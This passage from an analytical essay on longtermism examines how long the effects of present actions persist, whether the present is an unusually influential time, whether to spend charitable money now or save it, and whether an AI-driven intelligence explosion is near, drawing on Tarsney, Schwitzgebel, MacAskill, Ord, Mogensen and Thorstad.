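Since we can't settle the matter from history, Tarsney asks how long an effect would have to last for a longtermist project to do more good than ordinary charity. He considers projects that try to put the world into the better of two persistent states. If people would soon have reached the better state anyway, the project makes no lasting difference, however long that state lasts.

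An effect lasts until there is what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. A negative event takes the world out of the better state, and a positive one brings it into that state. After either kind, what the project achieved no longer matters in expectation. In his main example, the better state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. A later extinction would be a negative event. If humanity had already died out, the evolution of another intelligent species or the arrival of aliens would be a positive one.

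Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health. The alternative is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. He counts only the benefits of survival after those thousand years:

Expected value = *p* × the sum over all later times *t* of (value on Earth + value in settled star systems at *t*) × *e*^(−*rt*)

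Here *p* is how much the money raises the chance that humanity survives the thousand years, *r* is the yearly rate of nullifying events, and *e*^(−*rt*) is the chance that none has happened by time *t*.

Tarsney chooses most of the numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. To estimate *p*, he assumes that a thousand years of everyone working only on survival would raise its probability by only 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work available in that time, so *p* is 2 × 10^-14. He also assumes that life on Earth continues to provide 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually.

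In one version of the model, people also settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The settled region grows as a sphere, so the number of stars inside it rises roughly with the cube of time. In the other version, people never leave the Solar System and civilisation stops growing. The table shows the good the survival project does as a multiple of the good the health programme does.

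| Nullifying events per year | People settle space | People never leave the Solar System |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The survival project is better if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years with space settlement, or once every 83 million years without it. The rate matters so much with settlement because a tenfold fall in the rate makes the effect last ten times as long, and over that time the settlers reach up to a thousand times as many stars. Together, these can multiply the value by ten thousand.

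The second threshold looks very demanding because *p* is so small. If $1 million instead raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System held a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the project would be the better option as long as the rate was below 0.6% a year.

We also don't know the rate, or whether people will settle space, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities. Suppose we give space settlement only a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, give a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate of one in a million or lower. The survival project then does at least 47 times as much good as the health programme. The same reasoning helped the reformer with the uncertain loss rate, and its weakness in both examples is that most of the value comes from very unlikely cases. Tarsney thinks the combined probability behind the project's advantage could be as low as 10^-18.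 Someone who refuses to base decisions on such small chances could accept the calculation and still fund the health programme.

The reliability of such a small probability estimate also depends on the judgement behind it. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the most optimistic settlement scenario could have a probability as low as 10^-1000, which would remove its contribution altogether. Tarsney considers that overconfident but admits these judgements are partly subjective.

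### What the model covers

These numerical results all concern extinction and survival, which are unusually persistent states. The method also applies to reforms of values and institutions that aim to put the world into a lasting state. But Tarsney expects nullifying events to be more frequent for these reforms, because later people can more easily undo a reform or make the same one themselves. If the rate were 1% a year, a reform made today would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of still making a difference after a thousand years, when he starts counting the benefits.

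The results don't support the idea that ordinary good actions have large effects on the far future. Tarsney sets aside attempts to speed up progress, because they don't keep the world in one state when it would otherwise have been in another. He also doesn't estimate how the health programme might benefit later generations through education or economic growth. Beckstead's example of curing a child's blindness therefore needs a separate argument that the benefits continue or compound.

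A civilisation might last a very long time without staying good. If its institutions and morals keep swinging between good and bad, saving it could have close to zero expected value. Tarsney answers that the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence, though he thinks the worry deserves more study. Such swings are an even bigger problem for someone who wants to improve the quality of life rather than the chance of survival, because each swing can erase the improvement.

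### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that we cannot justifiably expect anything we do now to have a non-negligible positive effect more than a billion years from now.

His calculation shows how small chances of failure accumulate. If an action has a 50% chance of losing its good effects in each century, the chance that they last a billion years is one in 2^10,000,000. He then makes assumptions that he considers generous. He assumes a 1% chance that humanity survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values. After that, he assumes, the good effects have only a 1% chance of disappearing per million years. Even then, only 0.004% of the effects that reached that point would last a billion years.

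These figures weaken longtermism less than they seem to, because a future can be enormous without lasting a billion years. With a 1% chance of loss per million years, the good effects last 100 million years on average. Multiplying by the 1% chance of reaching that stage gives an expected one million years, the length of the whole future in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. We would still have to multiply by how much an action improves the odds to find its value, but the loss rate alone doesn't make that value negligible.

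The argument also assumes that the chances of failure are known and independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world will become so stable that good effects stop disappearing. An action's chance of lasting then never falls much below 10%, however many centuries pass. Schwitzgebel could reply that the chance of such stability is far below 10%, since he doubts that creative and intelligent descendants would let us bind them to our values forever.

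Schwitzgebel also compares these actions with voting. A single vote has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding an election with ten million voters. He thinks the chance that an action today leads to a trillion extra good lives in the very distant future must be many orders of magnitude lower, because so many people between now and then will have other plans. Yet Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies that spending $100,000 on it has a one in a billion chance of averting a catastrophe, which is only a hundred times lower than the chance of casting the decisive vote. Their estimate is for an event this century, so later people's plans matter only if those people could reverse the outcome.

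Schwitzgebel offers two further arguments. One is that we can't tell which actions would have good effects after a billion years. If humans are likely to wreck the planet within 10,000 years, it might be better for the other species if we died out peacefully now. He assigns a year with humans a value of 100, a year with only other species a value of 1, and a year on a wrecked planet a value of 0.5. Over a billion years, the peaceful exit comes out at about twice the value. He doesn't endorse this conclusion. He wants to show how easily we can invent a story about the distant future and attach numbers to it. (A later section asks whether we can know which outcomes to aim for.)

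The other argument is that if the universe lasts for ever, any action might have infinitely many good and bad effects, and the expected values of our options become undefined. This is a real problem for expected value generally, since it applies just as much to comparing giving money to charity with paying to burn down a neighbour's house. Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures of finite length. Schwitzgebel regards any such cutoff as a concession, because it means ignoring some of the future.

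He accepts that some actions could have predictable effects for a thousand years, and he supports many longtermist recommendations on those grounds. He expects the effects to become too unpredictable to count at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now. The trajectory argument depends on this happening late, but if an inflection point comes within a thousand years, what happens to the effect afterwards doesn't matter much.

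### Lasting until a later inflection point

An effect might have to survive only until some later lock-in, which would then preserve it, as in the earlier example of a new religion. Its chance of surviving that long depends on how long the wait is compared with how fast the effect fades. The next table shows the chance that an effect survives until the inflection point.

| Time until the inflection point | 1% chance of loss each year | 0.1% chance of loss each year |
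| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 82% | 98% |
| 100 years | 37% | 90% |
| 500 years | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 37% |

Even a fairly fragile reform will probably survive a wait of 20 years, but a reform has to be durable to survive 500. Historical evidence about persistence becomes relevant for the longer wait. It covers roughly that length of time, so it supports this mixed argument much better than it supports claims about millions of years.

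MacAskill's example is the Founders of the United States, whose values may still have influence when advanced AI arrives. If their influence had faced a 1% chance of ending each year since they drafted the Constitution in 1787, it would have had only a 9% chance of lasting until 2026. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 79%. The institutions they created still govern the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. If an intelligence explosion happens there and determines which values last, decisions made in the eighteenth century could affect people millions of years from now.

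But the Founders could not have planned this, since they did not know such a technology was possible. Their case shows that an effect can reach an inflection point, but not that anyone can aim for one centuries in advance. An institution that reaches one may also differ from what its founders intended. The original Constitution protected slavery, which later Americans abolished while keeping much of the rest of the document. Reformers today should expect later generations to revise their work in similar ways, for better or worse.

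We rarely know when an inflection point will come, so it is more realistic to give it some chance of arriving each year. If that chance is *h* and the effect's yearly chance of disappearing is *k*, the chance that the effect lasts until the inflection point is roughly *h*/(*h* + *k*). For a reform with a 1% yearly chance of disappearing, this is 83% if *h* is 5%, 50% if *h* is 1%, and 9% if *h* is 0.1%.

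The inflection-point argument and the long-run trajectory argument are therefore two ends of a scale. When *h* is much larger than *k*, nearly any reform will survive until the inflection point, and the main uncertainty is whether it improves the outcome. As *h* approaches zero, the reform has to last by itself, as the pure trajectory argument assumes. Between these extremes, two people who agree on how durable a reform is can still disagree about its value. If one puts *h* at 5% and the other at 0.1%, the first will think the reform about nine times as likely to reach an inflection point.

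## Whether the present is the time of greatest leverage

A donor who expects an inflection point can spend money now to influence it, or save the money for someone who will live closer to it. The better choice depends on how much influence people have today compared with those who could inherit the money.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) observed that people who accept longtermism usually also think there is at least a 10% chance that this is the most influential century ever. Many of those he knew would have said more than 30%. He found this striking, because believing that most value lies in the far future is no reason to think that we are unusually well placed to affect it. In the 2020 paper, he restated the claim in terms of people, saying that we are among the very most influential (for example, the top million) of the astronomical number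 who will ever live. He argued that this is quite unlikely.

### The base-rate argument

MacAskill begins with the prior, the probability we should give the claim before considering any specific evidence for it. He sets it using the self-sampling assumption, Bostrom's principle that we should reason as if we were a random member of the whole population. For example, if you live in Scotland and know nothing about your sense of humour, your chance of being one of the hundred funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

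If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million.

Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. The Bayes factor measures that strength as how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for a coming lock-in or a time of perils consisted of informal arguments about future events, and few outside critics had examined them in depth. He could not see why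 such arguments should count for three million times as much as such a trial.

The 2019 post has a more generous version, with a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this is the most influential century. Suppose people at the most influential time would certainly see signs of it, and people at other times would see equally convincing signs 1% of the time. The signs then have a Bayes factor of 100, which raises the probability to 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thought 1% was conservative, because the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars might all have looked decisive to people at the time. He put the probability that this is the most influential century between 0.1% and 1%, though he said this estimate felt "very made-up and very unstable".

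A Bayes factor of 10 million is not unusual in itself. Someone who reads the winning numbers on their lottery ticket gets evidence about that strong in a few seconds. So the argument also needs a reason to distrust this particular kind of evidence.

### Error as the likelier explanation

MacAskill finds the claim that the present is the time of greatest leverage "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet a dealer who sees a random-looking order has no reason to doubt that the pack was shuffled. If the cards come out in perfect order by suit, the dealer should suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that is a fairly plausible alternative explanation.

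Similarly, if we conclude that we live at the most influential time ever, a mistake in our reasoning is a plausible alternative explanation. Present events are easier to notice than remote ones. People who want more action on extinction risk also have a motive to exaggerate it, perhaps without realising, and MacAskill includes himself among them. (He also considered the possibility that we live in a simulation of an important period, but he was reluctant to prefer that to the duller explanation that some of the arguments are weak.)

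His historical example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states without delay because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was right that the opportunity was real. Qin had conquered the other states by 221 BC, although the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. But he had no grounds for comparing his own time with thousands of other ages.

People have also made the opposite mistake of failing to recognise signs of change. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that Lucretius and Isaac Newton both noticed many recent inventions and explained them by supposing that the world or the human race was young. Neither realised that progress might be speeding up. MacAskill correctly replied that such oversights don't make false alarms any rarer. But they do show that dismissing signs of change is not automatically safer.

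The suspicion of error weakens arguments that rely on someone's sense of historical importance more than it weakens arguments that rely on measurements. The next section examines one such measurement, how quickly AI systems are taking over the work of AI researchers.

### Priors that favour early times

In the comments on the 2019 post, Ord agreed that no available evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior, so he rejected the prior. He argued that extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so early generations should be more likely than late ones to live at the decisive time.

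Ord based his alternative on Laplace's law of succession. If an event has not happened in *n* periods and we know nothing else about its frequency, the law gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next period. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first decisive event this century would be about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, he said, so the coming century makes up a much larger share of human history than its length suggests, which raises the chance to about 5%. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 2.5%. From there, ordinary evidence could easily raise it above 10%.

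MacAskill had several objections:

- Ord's prior is for the claim that a decisive event will happen, which is different from the claim that we are among the most influential people. We might live through such an event and be unable to affect it.
- The same rule would tell the first person who ever lived that they had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions of people would follow.
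- The result depends on the starting date. Counting from the industrial revolution gives a very different answer from counting from the origin of our species.
- The probabilities need not add up. If exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives a total chance of only three-quarters that one of them is the most influential.

Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones, or where the future population is radically uncertain, so comparing on strength is unfair. But he conceded that his prior implies a decisive event would almost certainly have happened already, with only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one. He thought this counted against the prior but did not quite rule it out.

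But he also argued that MacAskill's approach proves too much, because it gives permanent lock-in in the next century almost no chance, whatever the evidence. We can't work out what a technology will do from the number of people who might live after it.

Mogensen objects instead that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy. If we knew this would happen, we would have no reason to worry about extinction, which is the reverse of what Parfit had in mind. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* future population is astronomical. If *N* is the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions, the prior that we are among the million most influential of them is then the average of 1/*N* over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of *N*.

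If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times as high as one in a million trillion. Raising it to a probability of 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is large but much less than 10 million.

William Kiely had made a similar point in the 2019 discussion. MacAskill accepted that he had averaged wrongly, but replied that the higher prior comes from futures with few people, where being the most influential matters much less. He thought longtermists should consider only the large futures. Kiely answered that people in a short future might have been able to make it a long one. Kiely seems to be right on MacAskill's own definition, because influence depends on the good that people can do, not on what they actually do, so a generation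 that could have prevented its own extinction was highly influential even though nobody came after it.

Mogensen's correction helps the case for preventing extinction more than the case for influencing lock-in, because a dictator's permanent empire could contain trillions of people, and the self-sampling prior would then be as low as MacAskill said. Someone who expects lock-in needs Ord's kind of prior, or very strong evidence, to conclude that the present is the time of greatest leverage.

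### Ways in which the present is unusual

MacAskill himself gives two arguments that the present is special, and considers both fairly strong. One is that everyone still lives on a single planet. The population is tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread across many stars, so a given amount of money is an unusually large share of the total. People can also communicate almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star would take about four years.

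The other is rapid growth, which he thinks is the best argument for the claim. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth near the present rate must therefore be temporary. While it lasts, people invent things unusually quickly, so they are more likely to come across a technology that decides the future.

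Neither argument applies only to our own lifetimes, because in several centuries people may still live on one planet and technology may still be advancing quickly. MacAskill adds that rapid change makes long-term projects harder to plan. In a stable world, longtermists would have an advantage because few others would compete to fund projects whose benefits come in the distant future.

### Whether influence will keep rising

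MacAskill makes an inductive argument that doesn't depend on a prior. He says people have become more influential over time, mainly because they have learned more about science and morality. We should expect that learning to continue, so the people who could inherit our resources will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill thinks this holds even for recent decades. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. We still don't know how large a disaster civilisation could survive, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. The answers could completely change what a longtermist should fund. He doesn't conclude that people should save forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to improve.

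Mogensen replies that MacAskill's evidence mostly compares us with everyone before us, and does little to show that people in 1600, say, were more influential than people in 1200. The claim that we are unusually influential compared with earlier generations should also have a low prior by MacAskill's own self-sampling rule. Mogensen also finds it surprising that influence should rise at all, since earlier people can affect everything that later people do. The result depends on leaving investment out of the definition of influence, which raises difficulties of its own.

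Shulman questioned MacAskill's claim that people a few decades ago could not have known about today's existential risks. Alan Turing and other computing pioneers discussed the possibility of machines more intelligent than people, and scientists in the early twentieth century worried about biological weapons. Shulman thought 1960 might have been a much better time than today to work directly on existential risk, because a donor could have founded whole fields of research. Founding a field usually does far more good per person than making an established one 1% larger. MacAskill came to think he had probably been wrong, but he wasn't sure he would have picked out AI in the 1950s, when something less important might have looked just as urgent.

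Later donors will know more, which favors waiting, but if many people come to share their aims, the best projects will already be funded. MacAskill replied that new fields will probably keep appearing, as they have in the past.

The inductive argument has a more serious weakness if an inflection point is near. A rising trend in knowledge does not guarantee that opportunities to use it will still exist. If a lock-in happens in 2050, the people of 2200 may understand ethics far better than we do but be unable to change anything important.

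### Only reachable times matter

A donor choosing between spending and saving needs to compare the present only with times to which they can pass resources. They don't need to know whether Li Si was more influential than we are, or whether someone will be in a million years. MacAskill accepts this and considers a restricted claim that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years.

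He finds the restricted claim more plausible but still unlikely. If 100 billion people live during that time, the prior probability that a given person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000. He says it is easier to argue that the next thousand years matter more than later millennia. Arguing that we are more influential than people in the next few centuries is harder, because living on one planet during rapid growth doesn't distinguish us from our great-grandchildren.

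He gives a similar answer to people who say that our time need only be enormously influential, not the most influential. If a later time will be even more influential, longtermists should send their resources there. This works only if the resources are likely to arrive and still be used well. A somewhat better opportunity in 300 years doesn't help a donor whose foundation will probably have abandoned its purpose by then.

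An intelligence explosion in the next few decades would be the kind of difference between us and our great-grandchildren that MacAskill did not find. He discussed that possibility in 2020 but didn't think the evidence was strong enough.

### How MacAskill's view changed

In 2019, MacAskill put the chance that this was the most influential century at 1% or less. But by 2025, he took seriously the prospect of an intelligence explosion in the near future, and estimated that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. The expected falls across all centuries can't add up to more than the total variance, so at most two later centuries could reduce it as much as this one.

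The two estimates measure different things, since the events of a century can settle a great deal even if no one has much ability to improve the outcome. Even so, the later estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that the present is probably not special.

The change appears to come more from the evidence than from the choice of prior. In 2020 he complained that the arguments generally didn't extrapolate trends or rest on well-understood mechanisms. His 2025 work with Moorhouse extrapolates trends in computing power and AI research, and his essay on persistence describes particular ways outcomes could last. Someone who starts from Ord's 5% needs only modest evidence, but someone who still accepts a prior of 1 in 100 million can reasonably ask whether this evidence amounts to a Bayes factor of 10 million.

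### A model of spending now or later

Trammell's model, in which the scale factor stands for influentialness, turns the choice into a calculation. As MacAskill describes it, the model discounts later spending for the yearly chance that extinction or lock-in will have made it pointless. In outline:

Total good = the sum, over every future year, of P(spending can still make a difference) × scale factor × benefit from the amount spent

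For a small donor, whose money is too little to affect the returns, this leads to a simple rule. Waiting another year is better if the investment return plus the yearly growth in the scale factor is greater than the yearly chance of losing the money plus the yearly chance that spending becomes pointless. (This is an approximation that works when all the rates are small.)

Money invested at 5% for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. If there is a 2% chance each year of losing everything, the expected growth falls to about 300-fold. At a 5% annual chance, the expected amount is only about 60% of the original sum.

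A fund can fail because someone takes the money or because its managers stop sharing the donor's values. In the 2019 discussion, MacAskill argued that a small donor could keep the combined risk below 2% a year by writing down precise values, choosing successors carefully, and spreading the money across several countries. He thought precise moral aims would last better than instructions tied to one situation, such as those in Benjamin Franklin's bequest to provide loans for apprentices.

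A commenter was much less optimistic, citing limited data on two groups of people whose commitment to their values had faded by 11% and 18% a year over five years. The same commenter guessed that charities with clear founding values keep them for about a decade after the founders leave. At that rate, a 5% return would not make up for the losses. Another participant mentioned the Ford Foundation, which now promotes goals quite different from Henry Ford's. MacAskill replied that some such changes are improvements, because later managers may better understand what is worth doing.

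A foundation that grew to own half the world's wealth would probably face new taxes. And if influence depends on a donor's share of the world economy, the relevant return is much lower than 5%, because the economy grows too.

A donor who saves for 200 years relies on an institution to keep its purpose for that long. The long-run trajectory argument similarly depends on reforms lasting. Someone who doubts that reformers can make their values last for centuries should be just as doubtful that a fund will keep its purpose.

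### What a near inflection point changes

Suppose money becomes useless for the far future after an inflection point, and is equally useful at any time before then. The next table shows the expected value of investing at 5% a year and spending later, as a multiple of the value of spending now, assuming the money isn't lost in any other way.

| Yearly chance of an inflection point | Spend in 10 years | Spend in 50 years | Spend in 200 years |
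| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 11 | 14,000 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 6.9 | 2,300 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00001 |

If the yearly chance of an inflection point is 5% or more, waiting loses value. But a donor who isn't sure of the chance can't simply use a middle value from the table. If yearly chances of 10% and 0.1% are equally likely, waiting 200 years has an expected value about 7,000 times that of spending now, almost all of it from the possibility that no inflection point comes. So a substantial chance of a near inflection point is not enough to justify spending now.

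Money may also do much more good just before an inflection point than at an ordinary time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one comes soon and a 50% chance that none comes for 200 years. If money did no more good now than at an ordinary time, a fund with a 2% yearly chance of being lost would do about 150 times as much good in expectation as spending now. Spending now is better if money does at least 300 times as much good before a near inflection point as at an ordinary time. If the chance of a near inflection point is only 10%, the required multiple rises to about 2,700.

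Greaves and MacAskill's published estimates contain differences of this size. On their restricted estimate of the future, money spent on AI risk does 2,000 times as much good as money spent on the asteroid survey and 5,000 times as much as money spent on health systems. If asteroids and pandemics are typical of what a donor could work on in 200 years, spending now would be clearly better than waiting at 50% and might be better at 10%. But the AI figure has the weakest evidence. If the fund's yearly chance of loss is 5% instead of 2%, these differences matter little, because waiting is worse even if an inflection point never comes.

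A donor might try to wait until just before an intelligence explosion. Investments in AI could grow very quickly as it began, and the money could then buy large amounts of research by AI systems. However, the donor might not recognise the moment, and some of the best opportunities would already have gone, because training experts, passing laws and negotiating agreements all take time. A government might also seize or freeze the assets during the upheaval. The commenter who worried about changing values also pointed out that the technology that would let a donor bind a fund permanently to its purpose is the same technology that makes lock-in possible, so by the time it exists, the donor should probably be spending.

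The pure trajectory argument gives much less reason to hurry. Waiting 200 years gives up only 0.02% of a million-year future, and later reformers may know far better which changes will last. The main reasons to act sooner are that a fund held for later use may not survive and that early changes can influence more of what follows. Under the inflection-point argument, better knowledge helps only if it arrives before the inflection point.

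None of this requires our time to be the most influential ever. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that even a 0.1% chance that it is might justify devoting significant resources to the work that would be best in that case, because so much would be at stake. He favoured having some longtermists work on near-term risks while others prepare for later opportunities.

The model also implies that large donors should spend some of their money now and save the rest, because their returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic and the scale factor stays constant, the best plan is to spend a fixed share of the fund each year, equal to the yearly chance that spending becomes pointless. Shulman estimated in 2019 that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, were spending perhaps 1–2% of their total resources a year or less, counting their future earnings and the resources of people who had yet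 to join. That would be about right for someone who thought the yearly chance was 1–2%, but someone who put it at 5% should have wanted them to spend at least two and a half times as much.

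## Whether an intelligence explosion is near

Someone who puts the yearly chance of an inflection point at 5% should spend much faster than someone who puts it at 0.1%. The case for the higher figure depends mainly on whether AI systems will soon take over much of the work of scientific research. The strongest prediction is that machine intelligence will improve itself faster and faster until it is far beyond ours. A weaker prediction is that, for roughly a decade, technology will advance about ten times as fast as it does now. Several of the best arguments against the stronger prediction do not refute the weaker one.

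### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defends the weaker prediction by comparing how fast human and AI research effort are growing. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much, grows about 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse get this figure by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.

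Growth in AI research effort hardly affects total research effort yet, because AI systems still contribute so little. Once AI reaches parity with human researchers, meaning that AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, the total grows at roughly the same rate as AI research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it could come well within one.

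They then estimate that producing a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. A rough calculation gives a similar number. At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century. Doing the same work ten times as fast takes at least ten times as much effort at each stage, so effort would have to grow at least 500-fold by the end.

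The next table shows how much each input grows in the ten years after parity in their two scenarios.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power for training | No growth | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Total AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

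Only the aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software then improves itself further, without more hardware. Such a loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of a loop that speeds up progress.

They don't need one, because their model gives more than 300 years' worth of progress even in the conservative scenario. They raise the requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. (The text says "ten billion-fold" here, but the paper's table gives ten million.) They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow down.

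The conclusion is less secure than that margin suggests. If algorithms stopped getting more efficient at parity, growth in computing power would raise research effort only 1,000-fold, which is enough for the simple model but too little once the need for experiments slows progress. To meet that higher requirement, algorithms would have to become about ten times as efficient. The rest of the margin comes from the scenario's assumption that they become 10,000 times as efficient in a decade while training runs stay the same size. MacAskill and Moorhouse also correctly say that research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. But it would then grow by 24% a year, and a century of progress in a decade requires it to nearly double each year.

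The allowance for experiments is also a guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fields such as mathematics and computer science could raise the average even if medicine barely sped up, and that AI systems could put enormous thought into designing each experiment. But if progress in most fields has to wait for physical results, extra thinking may add little. Some of the trends are uncertain too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the yearly growth in training compute at about 4.5-fold, but the research group Epoch's 90% confidence interval for 2022–2024 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

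### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) argues against the stronger prediction. Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level off. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026.

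He gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips also face physical limits, since transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

MacAskill and Moorhouse include the growing difficulty of research in their model, and Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of the hypothesis do the same. The disagreement is over whether research effort can grow fast enough to compensate. In the conservative scenario, effort would grow 18-fold in less than two years, but nobody knows how steeply the difficulty would rise at that pace.

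A single bottleneck can also stop runaway growth. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instantaneous but the remaining tenth can't be sped up, so the whole process runs only ten times as fast. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of progress into a decade. Someone could therefore accept his example, reject the singularity hypothesis and still expect the kind of decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. If only half the work can be sped up, though, the whole process could run at most twice as fast.

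Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The linear gains in chess and Go depend partly on the rating scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and adds that AI researchers have no agreed scale for measuring how fast intelligence is growing.

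The arguments for an intelligence explosion that Thorstad criticises are weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small increase in a designer's ability leads to a large increase in what they can design, citing Alan Turing's early work on computers. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of a field, when discoveries are easiest, is little evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom assumed that computer capacity had kept doubling with roughly constant research effort, but the effort had risen a great deal.

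Thorstad concludes that estimates of the risk from AI lack a firm scientific basis insofar as they rely on such an explosion. This would lower the leverage that Greaves and MacAskill calculated for AI safety, since they relied partly on a conference survey with a median risk of 5%. But Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. AI researchers also seem to distinguish between the stronger and weaker claims. In a 2016 survey that he cites, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, while more than half gave a weaker version of the explosion argument a probability above 40%.

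### Ord on the feedback loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems. Economists often model this as *dA*/*dt* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is the AI's capability. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially. If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Modellers expect the curve to fit reality for a while, but few if any take the infinity literally.

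*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this equation leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Somebody has to design, train and test an AI system before it can start on its successor. Any finite number of rounds can add only a finite amount of capability, so a singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, they all fit into four years.

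Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Better ways of training a model take months to develop, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He considers it plausible that capability will grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then at an increasing rate as AI takes over the work, and then exponentially again at a much higher rate until it levels off.

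Growth can still be very fast with a minimum generation time. Suppose capability doubles in every round of the two-year example, but no round can be shorter than three months. After three and a half years, capability grows 16-fold a year for as long as improvements remain to be found, though there is no singularity.

Ord also doubts that even this limited kind of explosion will happen. Programming may not be the bottleneck in AI research. Researchers also have to choose the right experiments and invent new approaches, which current systems haven't shown they can do. Even if AI could replace researchers completely, each further improvement might take more work than the last.

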